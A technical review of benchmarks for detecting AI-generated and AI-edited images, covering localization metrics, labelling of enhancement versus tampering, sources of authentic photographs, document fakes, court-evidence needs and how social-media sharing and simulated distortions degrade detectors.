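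ManipulationBench, the set of local edits in DailyBench, was made with newer models. Jiang and colleagues removed and replaced objects, and also had the inpainting model FLUX Fill redraw a random rectangle covering 30% of the picture.

The paper's abstract reports balanced accuracy of 43–67%, but these figures match the plain accuracy column in its results. Balanced accuracy ranges from 49.9% to 70.8% across the 17 detectors. The two measures differ because most of the subsets contain more edits than photographs. On those subsets, a detector that labels every image a real photograph gets a plain accuracy of about 38% and a balanced accuracy of 50%.

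The averages hide large differences between editors. The table gives the balanced accuracy of three visual detectors.

| Editor | PROBE | OmniAID | ForgeLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX Fill, random rectangle | 61.7% | 52.7% | 50.0% |
| FLUX Fill, objects | 62.9% | 53.4% | 50.0% |
| FLUX.2 klein | 65.5% | 56.4% | 50.1% |
| Step1X-Edit | 61.8% | 61.5% | 51.2% |
| Nano Banana 2 | 69.6% | 71.8% | 53.2% |
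| GPT-Image 2 | 82.5% | 63.1% | 93.5% |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 91.5% | 88.5% | 51.9% |

ForgeLens is close to chance on everything except edits by GPT-Image 2. It also flagged 98.9% of the images that GPT-Image 2 generated from scratch, but no more than about a quarter of those from any other generator. This would be expected if GPT-Image 2 redraws the entire photograph when it edits, leaving the same trace everywhere. A high score on its edits may therefore have little to do with finding the edit. To test this, ManipulationBench would need re-encoded controls or versions with the original background restored.

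Training a detector on fully synthetic images from a current generator hardly helps it detect local edits. When Jiang and colleagues retrained LTD on Qwen-Image, its score on fully synthetic images rose by almost 37 points, but its balanced accuracy on local edits rose only from 53.3% to 60.6%. No retrained detector exceeded 63.3% on the edits. A benchmark of fully synthetic images therefore can't replace one of edits, even when both use current models.

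### Twenty edits that circulated

WildAIGC-Bench includes 20 edited images found in public circulation, each paired with its original photograph. Yu and colleagues count a pair as correct only if the detector flags the edit and accepts the original. Because both pictures show the same scene, a detector cannot succeed just by flagging subjects or settings that look suspicious.

On 17 of the 20 pairs, most of the 24 detectors accepted both pictures. Gemini-3.8-Flash did best, with eight correct pairs, and Kimi-K3 had seven. No detector got the fire-hazard pair right. Based on Gemini's overall error rates, we would expect it to get about 12 pairs right, so these edits may be harder for it than the average fake, but with only 20 pairs a gap of four could be luck.

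Yu and colleagues also checked whether the visual detectors gave each edited image a higher fake score than its original. B-Free ranked 13 pairs in the right order but classified only four correctly, and three other detectors ranked 14 in the right order. A better threshold might classify more of those pairs correctly, although a single threshold may not work for all of them. The evidence that these detectors respond to the edits at all is weak. Random guessing would rank 14 or more pairs correctly about 6% of the time, and testing ten detectors makes it more likely that at least one would do so by chance.

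Twenty pairs are too few to rank detectors, but they test detectors on edits that people chose for changing what a photograph appeared to prove. Automatically generated edits can't test this. A larger collection of such pairs would be more useful than another hundred thousand automatic object swaps.

### Measuring whether a detector finds the edit

Localization scores compare the pixels that a detector marks with the pixels that the label marks. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU). If P is the set of pixels that the detector marks and T the set that is really altered, then:

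- IoU = (number of pixels in both P and T) / (number of pixels in P or T or both)

An IoU of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means no overlap. For one image, F1 equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU).

Pixel accuracy, the share of pixels that the detector classifies correctly, is a poor substitute because most edits are small. The median edit in the Inpainting Exchange set covers 4% of the image, or 40,000 pixels in an image of a million. The table compares four possible detector outputs for an edit of that size.

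| What the detector marks | Pixel accuracy | IoU |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 96% | 0 |
| A region of the right size that half overlaps the edit | 96% | 0.33 |
| The whole picture | 4% | 0.04 |
| Exactly the edit | 100% | 1 |

A detector that finds nothing gets the same pixel accuracy as one that points a reviewer to roughly the right place, but their IoU scores differ. The third row also gives a useful baseline, since a detector that marks the whole image always gets an IoU equal to the fraction of the image that was edited.

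Current localizers score low on mean IoU. On the photographs in UniAIDet, HiFi-Net scored 3.8%, SIDA 10.0% and FakeShield 17.6%.

A high IoU can also be misleading. When someone replaces the entire background of a portrait, the altered region is everything except the person. Uluirmak and Kurban point out that a program could then score perfectly by outlining the main subject, without detecting any manipulation. They therefore report local edits separately.

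TGIF2 shows a similar problem. Mareen and colleagues retrained TruFor on regenerated edits of objects, and its mean F1 was 0.65 on new edits of objects but 0.50 on edits inside random rectangles. In one test image, a model had redrawn part of a background sign, but the retrained TruFor marked an untouched tennis racket. A benchmark that edits only objects would not have revealed this weakness. Adding edits inside random rectangles to the training data raised the scores on object and rectangle edits to 0.72 and 0.78.

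IoU is also undefined when a localizer correctly marks nothing on an authentic image, because the formula divides zero by zero. Builders therefore usually average it over tampered images only, which means a localizer isn't penalized for marking regions of authentic images, even if it does so on every one. Uluirmak and Kurban avoid this problem by pooling the pixels of all images before computing F1, so that every pixel marked on an authentic image counts as an error. A simpler addition is to report the share of authentic images on which the localizer marks a region larger than some minimum area.

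### Masks or pixel differences

All these scores depend on what the label marks as altered. Most builders use the mask they gave the inpainting model. Shang and colleagues object that a model may leave many pixels inside the mask almost unchanged and alter others outside it. For example, if an editor removes a parked vehicle and its shadow, the shadow may lie outside the mask, and a detector that correctly marks that area as altered would lose points.

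Their benchmark, PIXAR, compares the edited picture with the original instead:

- D(x, y) = |original(x, y) − edited(x, y)|
- Pixel (x, y) counts as altered if D(x, y) > τ

The default threshold τ is 0.05, or about 13 of the usual 256 brightness levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1. The team aligns the two pictures before computing the difference, because some editors return an image with a slightly different size or framing. The test set has 40,000 images and covers eight kinds of edit, including removal, replacement, recolouring and changes to an object's attributes.

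In the team's main comparison, SIDA-7B reached an IoU of 11.8% when trained on masks and 15.0% when trained on pixel differences from the same images. The test used pixel differences as the correct answer, so the higher score doesn't show that they are the better label. A neutral test would score both versions against outlines of the changes drawn by people who had seen the original and edited images.

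Pixel differences have their own errors. If a model replaces a black oven with a similar black oven, the content is new but few pixels change much. Re-encoding can change pixels across the whole picture without altering any content. Shang and colleagues handle both cases by dropping edits whose changed pixels overlap the mask too little or are scattered over the picture. This gives clean labels but removes many of the images on which masks and pixel differences disagree most.

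The threshold affects the scores as well. When the team doubled τ to 0.1 for both training and testing, the IoU of its 7-billion-parameter model fell from 18.1% to 12.0%. Localization scores are comparable only if they are computed with the same threshold.

A benchmark can include both labels. BG-REAL stores one mask for the content that someone changed on purpose and another for every pixel that changed by more than 10 brightness levels. The first helps fact-checkers see what is false in the picture, and the second helps researchers study which traces a detector picked up.

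### Which edits to include

Builders also have to decide what their edits should vary. Dou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GIFTBench*, label 115,013 altered images along four axes:

| Axis | Values |
|---|---|
| Source of the manipulation | Splicing from another picture, copying within the picture, removal, AI editing |
| Target | Whole object, part of an object, background |
| Operation | Add, remove, replace |
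| Composition | One edit, several edits combined, edits from several sources |

The labels let researchers train a localizer on images with one value of a label and test it on images with the others. When Dou and colleagues trained localizers on one source and tested them on another, the localizers mostly missed altered pixels and marked few untouched ones. Scores also fell when a localizer trained on images with single edits was tested on images with several, because a second edit could shift its marks away from the first.

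The axes aren't independent. Background edits in GIFTBench tend to be larger than object edits and to have fainter edges, so a lower score on backgrounds could come from any of these properties. Dou and colleagues therefore treat their results as patterns associated with an axis, not as effects of changing a single property. A benchmark could measure the effect of the operation alone by including an addition, a removal and a replacement made in the same region of the same photograph with the same model.

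Two of GIFTBench's sources, splicing and copying, don't require AI, so they are useful as a further control in an AI benchmark. A detector that flags them as often as AI edits is detecting tampering in general. A court may want that, but it doesn't justify a label such as "AI-generated".

### Where enhancement ends and tampering begins

Cropping and ordinary colour correction are easy to label, since neither adds AI content. Removing an object with AI is just as easy to label, because it changes what the photograph appears to record.

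AI enhancement is harder to label. The prompt that Yu and colleagues give to multimodal models counts it as fake but exempts colour adjustment, so a photograph whose colours a phone has corrected with AI fits both the rule and the exemption. Under Zhang and Wan's definition, a photograph that has only passed through a generator's autoencoder is synthetic, because a model produced all its pixels. DDA-COCO, the test set of Chen and colleagues, also labels such copies fake, but BG-REAL labels nearly the same images authentic and uses them as controls. Corvi2023 flags 91% of re-encoded photographs, so it would score very well under Zhang and Wan's definition or DDA-COCO's labels and very badly under BG-REAL's.

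Part of the confusion comes from using one label for both whether AI produced any pixels and whether the content changed. For example, re-encoding a photograph with an AI model produces AI pixels without changing the content, while pasting a person into a photograph by hand changes the content without adding AI pixels. If builders record both facts for every image, users can apply whichever rule fits their purpose.

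Enhancement can also be combined with tampering. Mareen and colleagues enlarged spliced edits to twice their size with Real-ESRGAN, a popular AI enhancement tool, then shrank them back. CAT-Net's F1 fell from 0.87 to 0.06, whereas ordinary resizing lowered it only to 0.76. An image can therefore need both the "enhanced" and "tampered" labels, which a scheme that treats them as exclusive classes doesn't allow.

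Researchers can measure whether enhancement changes content. They could take sharp photographs of number plates, signs and faces, shrink them, and restore each one twice, once with an AI enhancer and once with ordinary enlargement. People who have not seen the originals would then write down each plate number or match each face. If they confidently misread the AI-enhanced images but were unsure about the ordinary enlargements, the enhancer would be creating false evidence, and benchmark builders should label its output at that strength as tampered. WildAIGC-Bench already contains one such case, the reconstructed footage with facial details that the recording doesn't show.

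Fact-checkers and judges could help label the operations still in dispute. Researchers would show them a photograph before and after each operation, along with the claim the photograph is meant to support, and ask whether the change would affect their decision. Operations on which nearly everyone agrees would get a fixed label. The rest would go in a separate group, excluded from both recall and the false-positive rate.

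Builders also need to know how common enhancement is among genuine photographs. Suppose 30% of the authentic images a newsroom receives have gone through an AI enhancer, and a detector flags 90% of those and 2% of the rest. The detector's false-positive rate would be 2% on a benchmark without enhanced photographs, but 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 2%, or 28.4%, in that newsroom.

Researchers could score the same detectors three times, first counting enhanced photographs as authentic, then counting them as fake, and then leaving them out. If the detectors ranked in the same order each time, the treatment of enhanced photographs would matter little when choosing between them. If the order changed, no single ranking would serve both a platform that labels all use of AI and a court that wants to know whether a photograph is false.

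## Which photographs and subjects to include

A newsroom that receives many enhanced photographs will see more false alarms than a benchmark without them predicts. The same goes for any other kind of photograph that the benchmark leaves out. The false-positive rate depends only on authentic images, so adding fakes or generators can't correct it:

- False-positive rate in use = sum over all kinds of photograph of (share of that kind × false-positive rate on that kind)

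A detector's false positive rate can differ widely between collections of real photographs. UniFD wrongly flagged about 1% of the photographs in DailyBench, which come from a web collection scored for visual appeal. *A Benchmark & Dataset for Detecting AI-Manipulated Visual Evidence*, by McConvey, Ebrahimi and colleagues, reports that UniFD flagged 16.8% of authentic surveillance frames, dashcam stills and consumer photographs.

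### Older web photographs and current phone pictures

Many benchmarks and training sets take their photographs from ImageNet (2009) or COCO, a 2014 collection of everyday scenes. Both consist of pictures downloaded from the web, which are usually small. A typical COCO photograph is 640 by 480 pixels, while a current phone commonly saves photographs of about 4,000 by 3,000, with roughly forty times as many pixels. Larger web scrapes such as LAION also contain adverts and product shots, and any scrape made since 2022 is likely to include AI images.

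A current phone also processes a picture much more heavily than an older camera did. It typically records several frames, then aligns and merges them, which averages away much of the sensor noise. It then brightens the shadows, tones down the highlights and sharpens the edges, and many phones use a neural network for some of these steps. A detector that treats missing camera noise or an unusually clean look as a sign of generation could therefore flag an ordinary phone photo as AI-generated.

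*SSAFE* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces RealWorldBench, which tests detectors on modern photographs. Its real images come from 20 iPhone and Samsung Galaxy models and from stock sites such as Pexels. The team removed AI images from the stock pictures by hand. The fakes come from 28 recent generators, with roughly 600 to 1,100 images from each.

The team's detector uses PE-Core, an existing image encoder, to turn each picture into a list of numbers, and a linear classifier to convert those numbers into a fake score. The team kept the encoder, the type of classifier, the threshold of 0.5 and the test images the same, and changed only the training set.

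| Training set | Training images | Generators | Photographs accepted | Recall | ROC AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFake sample | 50,000 | 35 | 29.7% | 94.9% | 0.875 |
| AIGIBench | 288,000 | 2 | 65.6% | 78.4% | 0.815 |
| Universal | 50,000 | 28 | 96.8% | 95.3% | 0.995 |
| Curated | 10,000 | 8 | 98.3% | 94.4% | 0.990 |

The version trained on OpenFake wrongly flagged 70.3% of the photographs. On OpenFake's own photographs, versions trained on 5,000 to 100,000 of its images flagged less than 1%, so testing only on those photographs would not have revealed the problem. A higher threshold would have removed some of the false alarms, since the AUC of 0.875 means the classifier still ranked most fakes above most photographs. Training on OpenFake doesn't always cause so many false alarms. Livernoche and colleagues' own network, trained on the full dataset, flagged only 2.4% of the real images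 in their social media test.

The four training sets differ in their photographs, fakes and size, so the table can't show how much of the range is due to the photographs. Another comparison by Lee and colleagues comes closer to isolating their effect. They first trained the classifier on 45,000 images from AIGI-Holmes, an existing dataset whose photographs come from ImageNet, COCO and a similar collection called LSUN. On SocialRF, a part of AIGIBench, the classifier caught 99.5% of the fakes but recognized only 41.8% of the photographs as real.

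The team then created the Universal set by adding just 5,000 newer photographs from Pexels, Pixabay and other web sources, leaving the fakes unchanged. Accuracy on SocialRF rose from 70.7% to 96.3%. If both classes count equally, as the first figure implies, the classifier must now have classified at least 92.6% of the photographs as real, so the additions removed most of the false alarms.

In-camera processing may not have caused the false alarms on RealWorldBench. PE-Core's standard input is 448 by 448 pixels, so a phone picture is shrunk to about a ninth of its original width and loses most of its fine detail. The classifier may instead have responded to subject, lighting or general polish. A detector that uses full-resolution crops could fail on different photographs.

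RealWorldBench also has weaknesses. The two best training sets include pictures from Pexels and Pixabay, and RealWorldBench uses the same kind of site, so the 98.3% may not hold for photographs from elsewhere. The results don't separate phone pictures from stock pictures. The paper reports over 11,000 phone pictures, but its counts for individual phones add up to 1,093, and five phone models account for 70% of those.

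Pictures from one phone tend to resemble each other, so each adds less information. If errors on pictures from the same phone had a correlation of 0.05, the 1,093 pictures would provide about as much information as 150 independent ones. Builders should therefore collect a few pictures from each of many people and phones, for the same reason they should collect a few fakes from each of many generators.

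### How to know that a photograph is authentic

AI images that slip into the authentic class make good detectors look worse. If c is their share of that class, then:

- Measured false-positive rate = (1 − c) × true false-positive rate + c × recall on the mislabelled images

Builders of a benchmark for accurate detectors need strong evidence that their photographs are authentic, because even a few mislabeled AI images can inflate the measured false-positive rate. Suppose 2% of the images labeled as photographs are AI images, and a detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the real photographs. Its measured false-positive rate would be 2.8%, almost three times the true rate.

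Benchmark builders have the strongest evidence that a photograph is real when they take it themselves, because they know the device and its settings and can keep the original file. Some phones also record how an image was made. The Pixel 10, for example, attaches a record of edits and any use of generative AI, using the C2PA standard, according to Tech Newsday's *Google scales AI detection efforts with AI watermarking tech SynthID*. Such records can disappear or change as files move between platforms, so a missing record proves nothing. Relying on the builders' own photographs also limits the range of subjects, because a research team rarely photographs a flood or a border crossing.

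A benchmark can also use photographs that can be shown to predate modern generators. McConvey and colleagues take some of their surveillance frames from a 2011 dataset and their consumer photographs from a 2013 one, both older than the first GAN. This makes an AI origin practically impossible, but it doesn't measure false alarms on photographs from current phones. If the fakes look newer than the photographs, a detector can also use apparent age as a shortcut. The team limits this risk by making 650 of its 785 fakes from photographs in the same old datasets.

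Credited archives offer current pictures of real events, with a named photographer and an editor who can answer questions. But they are weighted towards professional work, as are the news galleries in WildAIGC-Bench. Stock sites have more variety, but their evidence of an image's origin is weaker because it largely depends on what the uploader declares.

The owner's word is the weakest evidence that a photograph wasn't made or edited with AI, as a dispute in October 2026 shows. *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (Kohli, 2026) announced a public Google website that checks images for the SynthID watermark. The site recognises only images from the tools of Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao (Novak, 2026, *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes*). Two weeks after the launch, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) published an investigation in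 which Google's detector had labelled five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, which the people who had posted them denied.

Both sides could have been partly right, since an assistant might have tidied up a genuine photograph with an AI tool without telling the politician. Google told the charity that the watermark can't show whether AI made a whole image or only modified one, according to Full Fact's *A fact checker's guide to spotting if something is AI*.

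The tool could also have been wrong. In *Warning*, Schenk (2026) found that the SynthID check in Google's Gemini chatbot appeared to mix up results within a single chat, producing both false alarms and misses. Berg (2026), a photographer, reported to Google that the detector flagged authentic photographs after ordinary processing in Adobe Lightroom, though nobody appears to have confirmed this.

Google updated its detector after the investigation, so a false-positive rate measured before the update may no longer apply. The update alone doesn't show whether the five pictures were authentic, because Google may have corrected false readings of the watermark or only changed how the tool reports minor edits.

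Owners may also answer a different question from the one the builder needs answered. Full Fact's *SNP edited image sows confusion online* concerns a press photograph, shared by the Scottish politician John Swinney, with garbled writing on some signs. When asked whether anyone had used AI, his party didn't answer directly. A spokesperson said the picture was "edited quickly" to make a billboard easier to see, and that the people in it were real. Independent agency photographs of the same event, which showed a darker billboard and legible signs, were better evidence than the party's statement.

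Dropping photographs whose authenticity is disputed can remove the cases that cause false positives, because a dispute may have begun when a detector flagged an authentic picture. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, describes an authentic café video that the commercial detector Hive flagged, apparently because a filter had blurred its background. A benchmark without such material would make Hive look more reliable than it is. Builders should therefore settle each label from the original file and independent pictures before they run any detector, and record which kind of evidence supports the label. Users could then check whether the false-positive rate is higher on the photographs with the weakest evidence.

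### Documents, screenshots and other pictures of text

Most benchmarks show scenes and objects, and REALIS filters out images dominated by text. But a fake receipt, exam notice or chat screenshot can convey a complete false claim without showing any scene. *SYNCRED-BENCH* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 600 such fakes in English and Chinese, with 100 in each of six categories: media pages, official notices, platform interfaces, credentials and receipts, charts and dashboards, and exam or admission material. The fakes also imitate the ways such images circulate, for example as scans, faxes, cropped screenshots or photographs of a screen.

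To measure false alarms, the team collected FP450, a set of 450 real images of the same kinds. They then compared detectors at a false-positive rate of at most 5% on that set, which allows at most 22 false alarms.

| Family | Mean recall | Median recall | Best in family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multimodal models (15) | 10.5% | 0.5% | Claude Opus 4.6, 69.5% |
| Commercial services (3) | 57.6% | 50.4% | Hive, 75.2% |
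| Open visual detectors (3) | 2.9% | 2.8% | Deepfake-vs-Real, 3.3% |

The multimodal models varied widely around their mean. With false positives limited to 5%, Opus and its smaller relative Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught more than half of the fakes, while none of the other 13 models caught more than 13%, and six caught none. GPT-4o, one of those six, normally caught 20.7% with a false-positive rate of 9.6%, but every stricter cut-off on its stated confidence either exceeded the limit or caught no fakes. Its recall on this benchmark therefore depends on the real images as much as on the fakes.

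The scoring rule also puts cautious models at a disadvantage. Yang and colleagues kept a model's normal setting if it already met the false-positive limit. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 12.7% with a false-positive rate of 0.4%, but a looser threshold might have caught more fakes and still met the limit.

When the models wrongly accepted a fake, 66.1% of their explanations cited its orderly layout or template, and 61.1% cited familiar features of a screenshot or interface. These stated reasons may not have caused the errors, but they fit the results. Mean recall was 34.4% on fakes that looked like clean digital images and 18.1% on fakes that looked like photographs of a screen, where glare and blur could seem to explain any flaws. People had trouble too. In a test with 20 students, individual judgments caught 60.2% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 35.8% of the real images.

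It's unclear from these results whether the fakes are hard to detect because of their text and layout or because of the model that generated them. All 600 come from GPT Image 2, the only model the team found could make them reliably, so a detector that is weak on that model's images would do badly whatever the subject. To separate the two explanations, researchers could also use GPT Image 2 to generate ordinary scenes and run the same detectors on both sets.

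The real images also have problems. The team found them by web search and checked the source page only where one was available. Because the web has few faxes and cropped views, the team imitated them by editing other real images, for instance by removing colour and sharpness to suggest a fax. GPT Image 2 drew the fax effects in the fakes, so a detector could learn to recognise the difference in processing. Genuine faxes and screen photographs collected from offices would be a better test, although many would contain private information.

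### Photographs offered as court evidence

In court, a false alarm can discredit genuine evidence. It also strengthens what legal scholars call the liar's dividend, the advantage a dishonest party gains from being able to dismiss a real photograph as fake. McConvey and colleagues therefore consider false alarms the more damaging error in this setting.

Their benchmark has 720 authentic and 785 manipulated images, divided into surveillance frames, dashcam stills and consumer photographs. Of the manipulated images, 349 have altered conditions, such as the weather or time of day, and 301 have one altered element, such as the colour of a traffic light or visible damage to an object. The other 135 are complete fabrications. The prompts imitate those an ordinary person would write for a consumer tool, and each asks for a single change. The team records the source, generator and type of edit for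 every image so users can see which changes a detector misses.

The best of four released detectors, D3, caught 47% of the manipulated images and wrongly flagged 22% of the authentic ones. If a party submitted ten authentic photographs and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 92%. To bring that chance below 5%, a detector would need a false-positive rate of about 0.5%.

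A benchmark needs many authentic images to show that a detector meets such a standard. If a detector makes no errors on n authentic images, the 95% upper limit on its false-positive rate is about 3/n. A perfect result on all 720 authentic images would give a limit of 0.4%. If those images were split evenly among the three kinds, a perfect result on one kind would give a limit of 1.25% for that kind. A court that deals mainly with dashcam stills would need more of them, especially since D3's AUC was 0.55 on dashcam stills and 0.78 on consumer photographs.

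The team used no source frame twice, so none of the authentic images is the original of an edited one. This prevents near-duplicates, but it also rules out the kind of paired test that Yu and colleagues ran on circulated edits. Adding the originals as a separate set would allow it. The benchmark also needs photographs from current phones, because people will submit those as evidence and the 2013 consumer photographs can't represent them.

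### One general benchmark or several specific ones

The SYNCRED-Bench results suggest that the best detector for one use isn't always the best for another. At their normal settings, Claude Opus 4.6 caught 90% of the fake official notices and Hive caught 67%. On fakes that looked like photographs of a screen, Opus caught 39% and Hive caught 95%. Someone who checks notices would therefore choose a different detector from someone who checks screen photographs, and the overall scores of 69.5% and 75.2% wouldn't help either of them choose. A single benchmark makes detectors easier to compare and lets its builders spend their whole budget on one set of generators, and it works well if the same detector is best for every use.

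Uses also differ in the authentic images they need, the errors they tolerate, and how common fakes are. AI-generated false content makes up nearly a quarter of what one charity checks, according to Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026), but that share may not apply to court exhibits or insurance claims.

To decide whether different uses need separate benchmarks, researchers could run about twenty detectors on several image sets, each specific to one use and all made with the same generators. They would split each set randomly in half and measure how well the detector rankings on the two halves agree. If the rankings for two uses agree about as well as the rankings on those halves, one benchmark is enough for choosing a detector for both. If they agree much less, each use needs its own ranking.

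A shared ranking still wouldn't give each user an error rate. To provide one, builders could combine a common set of fakes with a separate set of authentic images for each use, and add fakes of the subjects that matter for that use. Measuring a false-positive rate near 5% to within 2 percentage points takes about 450 independent authentic photographs, which a newsroom or court service could collect from its own files.

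## How sharing changes images and whether it can be simulated

Images that reach a newsroom, real or fake, have usually passed through several apps, each of which may have shrunk, cropped or compressed them. A benchmark made only of files that have never been shared will therefore tend to overstate how well detectors work in practice. To correct this, builders can send their images through real platforms or simulate these changes on their own computers.

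### What each step does to the pixels

A social network typically converts an uploaded image to another format, resizes it, enhances it and compresses it as a JPEG, according to *Pay Less Attention to Deceptive Artifacts* (2025). Resizing and compression remove much of the fine detail that many detectors rely on.

To shrink an image, software computes each new pixel as a weighted average of several old ones. *TrueFake* (Dell'Anna, Montibeller and Boato, 2025) found that Facebook shrank every picture wider than 720 pixels to that width. Suppose a generator leaves a faint pattern that repeats every two pixels in an image 1,024 pixels wide. In Facebook's copy, the pattern would have to repeat every 1.4 pixels, which is too fine for a grid of pixels to show, so it fades out or turns into a weaker, coarser pattern. A phone photograph 4,000 pixels wide ends up with only about 3% as many pixels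 and loses most of its sensor noise.

JPEG compression divides the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a mixture of 64 wave patterns, from coarse to fine. It then rounds the strength of each pattern:

- Restored strength = q × round(c / q)

Here c is the original strength and q is the step size. A pattern of strength 6 comes back as 5 if the step is 5, but disappears if the step is 20, because 6/20 rounds to zero. Lower quality settings use larger steps, and the finest patterns generally get the largest steps because people hardly notice those patterns. The rounding also leaves faint edges between blocks, which detectors can mistake for signs of forgery.

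Saving the file again with the same settings changes little, because the strengths are already multiples of q. But if someone crops or resizes the picture before saving it again, the new blocks don't line up with the old ones, so the save rounds a new set of values and adds a second grid of block edges.

A screenshot copies the display instead of the file. The device has usually resized the picture to fit the screen. The copy loses the original metadata and may include a caption or the app's buttons. Many devices save screenshots as PNGs, which are lossless, so a PNG may contain artifacts from earlier JPEG compression that its format doesn't reveal.

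Photographing a picture on a screen adds traces of both the screen and the camera. The screen shows the picture as a grid of coloured dots, and the camera's sensor samples it with another grid. When the spacing of these two fine grids differs slightly, they produce broad bands called a moiré pattern, as *Moiré Video Authentication* (2026) explains. The lens adds blur, the screen may add glare, and the camera adds noise and its own colour processing. The new file therefore has real camera traces even if the picture on the screen was fake, and a detector that treats those traces as evidence of authenticity may accept it.

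### Sending images through real platforms

For TrueFake, Dell'Anna and colleagues uploaded 60,000 images, a third of them photographs, to Facebook, X and Telegram, and downloaded the copies. They trained six detectors only on unshared images, then tested them on the copies. Sharing on Facebook reduced the detectors' performance the most. The table averages the team's figures for four of the detectors over eight generators and two collections of photographs.

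| Detector | Recall, unshared | Recall, Facebook copies | False-positive rate, unshared | False-positive rate, Facebook copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPR | 60% | 6% | 1% | 0% |
| Prompt2Guard | 91% | 54% | under 1% | 0% |
| MISLNet | 61% | 76% | 2% | 58% |
| CLIP-D | 93% | 88% | 4% | 11% |

NPR, which uses relations between neighbouring pixels, classified nearly everything that Facebook had processed as real. MISLNet's recall rose only because it flagged more images of both kinds, including over half of the photographs. CLIP-D, which uses broader features of the image and was trained on JPEG-compressed images, had the smallest drop in performance.

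X is a useful control because it left images of up to 768 by 768 pixels unchanged. NPR's recall on images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, which are within that limit, stayed at about 42% after sharing on X. Its recall fell from 100% to 62% on the larger images from Stable Diffusion XL. This is good evidence that the platform's processing caused the drop.

The same rule can create a shortcut, because X will compress only the photographs if they are large and the fakes are small.

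To build RRDataset, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation*, sent 10,000 photographs and 10,000 AI images through two to six rounds of sharing on eight platforms, including WhatsApp, WeChat and Instagram. They also printed or displayed each image and then re-digitized it in one of four ways: scanning a print, or photographing a print, a screen or a projection.

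The team tested 17 detectors and ten multimodal models. It had trained all but one of the detectors on GenImage and then on 2,500 unshared images from RRDataset. The averages below are calculated from its results.

| Condition | Recall, 17 detectors | False-positive rate, 17 detectors | Recall, 10 multimodal models | False-positive rate, 10 multimodal models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original files | 73.0% | 15.3% | 45.5% | 6.5% |
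| Shared | 48.0% | 11.5% | 40.1% | 8.8% |
| Re-digitized | 34.4% | 15.3% | 39.8% | 13.9% |

Individual detectors differed widely, which the averages don't show. SAFE caught 98.3% of the original fakes but only 0.9% of the shared ones. DIRE and DNF, which use a diffusion model to examine an image, still caught about 90% after sharing, but only 1.4% and 0.05%, respectively, after re-digitization. DRCT-ConvB had the best overall accuracy. It caught 93.5% of the original fakes, 92.8% after sharing and 64.3% after re-digitization, and it wrongly flagged at most 5% of the photographs in any condition.

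GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2 Flash were the best multimodal models at detecting the original fakes. Their recall fell by 14 to 20 points after sharing and by 23 to 27 after re-digitization. The other seven had detected fewer than half of the original fakes, so their recall had less room to fall, and the average across all ten models therefore looks more stable than the recall of the best three. GPT-4o's false-positive rate also rose from 7% to 23% on re-digitized photographs.

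These ten models are now old, and their exact scores may be unreliable. Grok-2 and Hunyuan have the same accuracy on photographs to two decimal places, both on original files and after re-digitization. This is very unlikely to happen by chance over 10,000 photographs, so the team may have tested these models on far fewer images, or the results may contain an error.

### Simulating the damage with random chains

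Uploading thousands of images is slow, and platforms limit automated access. A simulation can process any number of images, and its builders know exactly what happened to each one. According to *Generalized Design Choices for Deepfake Detectors* (2025), AI-GenBench uses a fairly mild simulation that applies JPEG compression up to three times at varying quality.

The NTIRE 2026 challenge, a competition held with a computer vision conference, used much harsher distortions. *NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset of 108,750 photographs and 185,750 fakes from 42 generators. The organisers distorted half of the validation and test images, using 36 types of transformation across the stages of the competition. They applied one to five random transformations in sequence to each of these images, drawing each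 from a different group, such as blur, noise or compression, and setting its strength at random. They used the same procedure for photographs and fakes.

Of 511 registered participants, 20 teams submitted valid final solutions. The winner, MICV, had a ROC AUC of 0.997 on clean images and 0.972 on distorted ones, and the runner-up, Ant International, scored nearly the same. The third-place team reached 0.925 on distorted images. The ninth-place team, Shallow Real, scored 0.995 on clean images but 0.834 on distorted ones, so it would have looked almost as good as the winner if only clean images had been tested.

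The leading scores show how well teams can prepare for a known kind of damage. One team applied the organisers' own distortion program to every training image. The third-placed team inspected the validation images and added three more distortions to match them. The organisers changed the mix of distortions between stages to limit such tuning, but teams still knew the general design. The best systems also need a lot of computing power. Ant International's processes about 2.2 images a second on one data-centre chip, or roughly 190,000 a day.

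REALIS comes from many of the same researchers and uses a similar procedure, with 35 transformations:

1. Draw a number from one to five, each equally likely.
2. Pick that many of ten groups of transformations, and one transformation from each.
3. Give each transformation a strength from level 1, which is barely perceptible, to level 5, which is severe but leaves the picture recognisable. Apply them one after another.
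4. Add an invisible watermark to 35% of the images, and shrink 75% of them to between 30% and 80% of their size.
5. Save the result as a JPEG of quality 95.

In the images released by Gushchin and colleagues, about 23% of the transformations are at level 5, the strongest, and about 13% are at level 1, the weakest, although the paper describes both levels as rare. If the levels are independent, about half of the images undergo at least one transformation at level 5.

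On the processed version of REALIS-Expert, the best pretrained visual detector had a ROC AUC of 0.550, barely better than guessing. The best detector after training on REALIS was UniFD, which scored 0.752, compared with 0.823 on clean images. Its training included ordinary blur, noise, cropping and compression, but several other kinds of transformation were reserved for the test. Another retrained detector, DMID, beat UniFD on clean images but fell to about 0.63 on processed ones. The best multimodal model, Gemma-4 31B, scored 0.622 on the processed images without special training.

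### False alarms or missed fakes

REALIS attributes much of the loss to false alarms on photographs. It compared the error rates of 14 detectors before and after processing, at a fixed threshold. The four multimodal models among them flagged more photographs and missed fewer fakes under every group of transformations, so they leaned towards calling damaged images fake. The visual detectors generally made more errors of both kinds after processing.

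Ordinary JPEG compression and repeated compression mainly caused visual detectors to miss more fakes, while compression by a neural network mainly caused false alarms. These may be the same kind of false alarm that detectors raise on photographs re-encoded by a diffusion model, since both processes use an encoder and a decoder.

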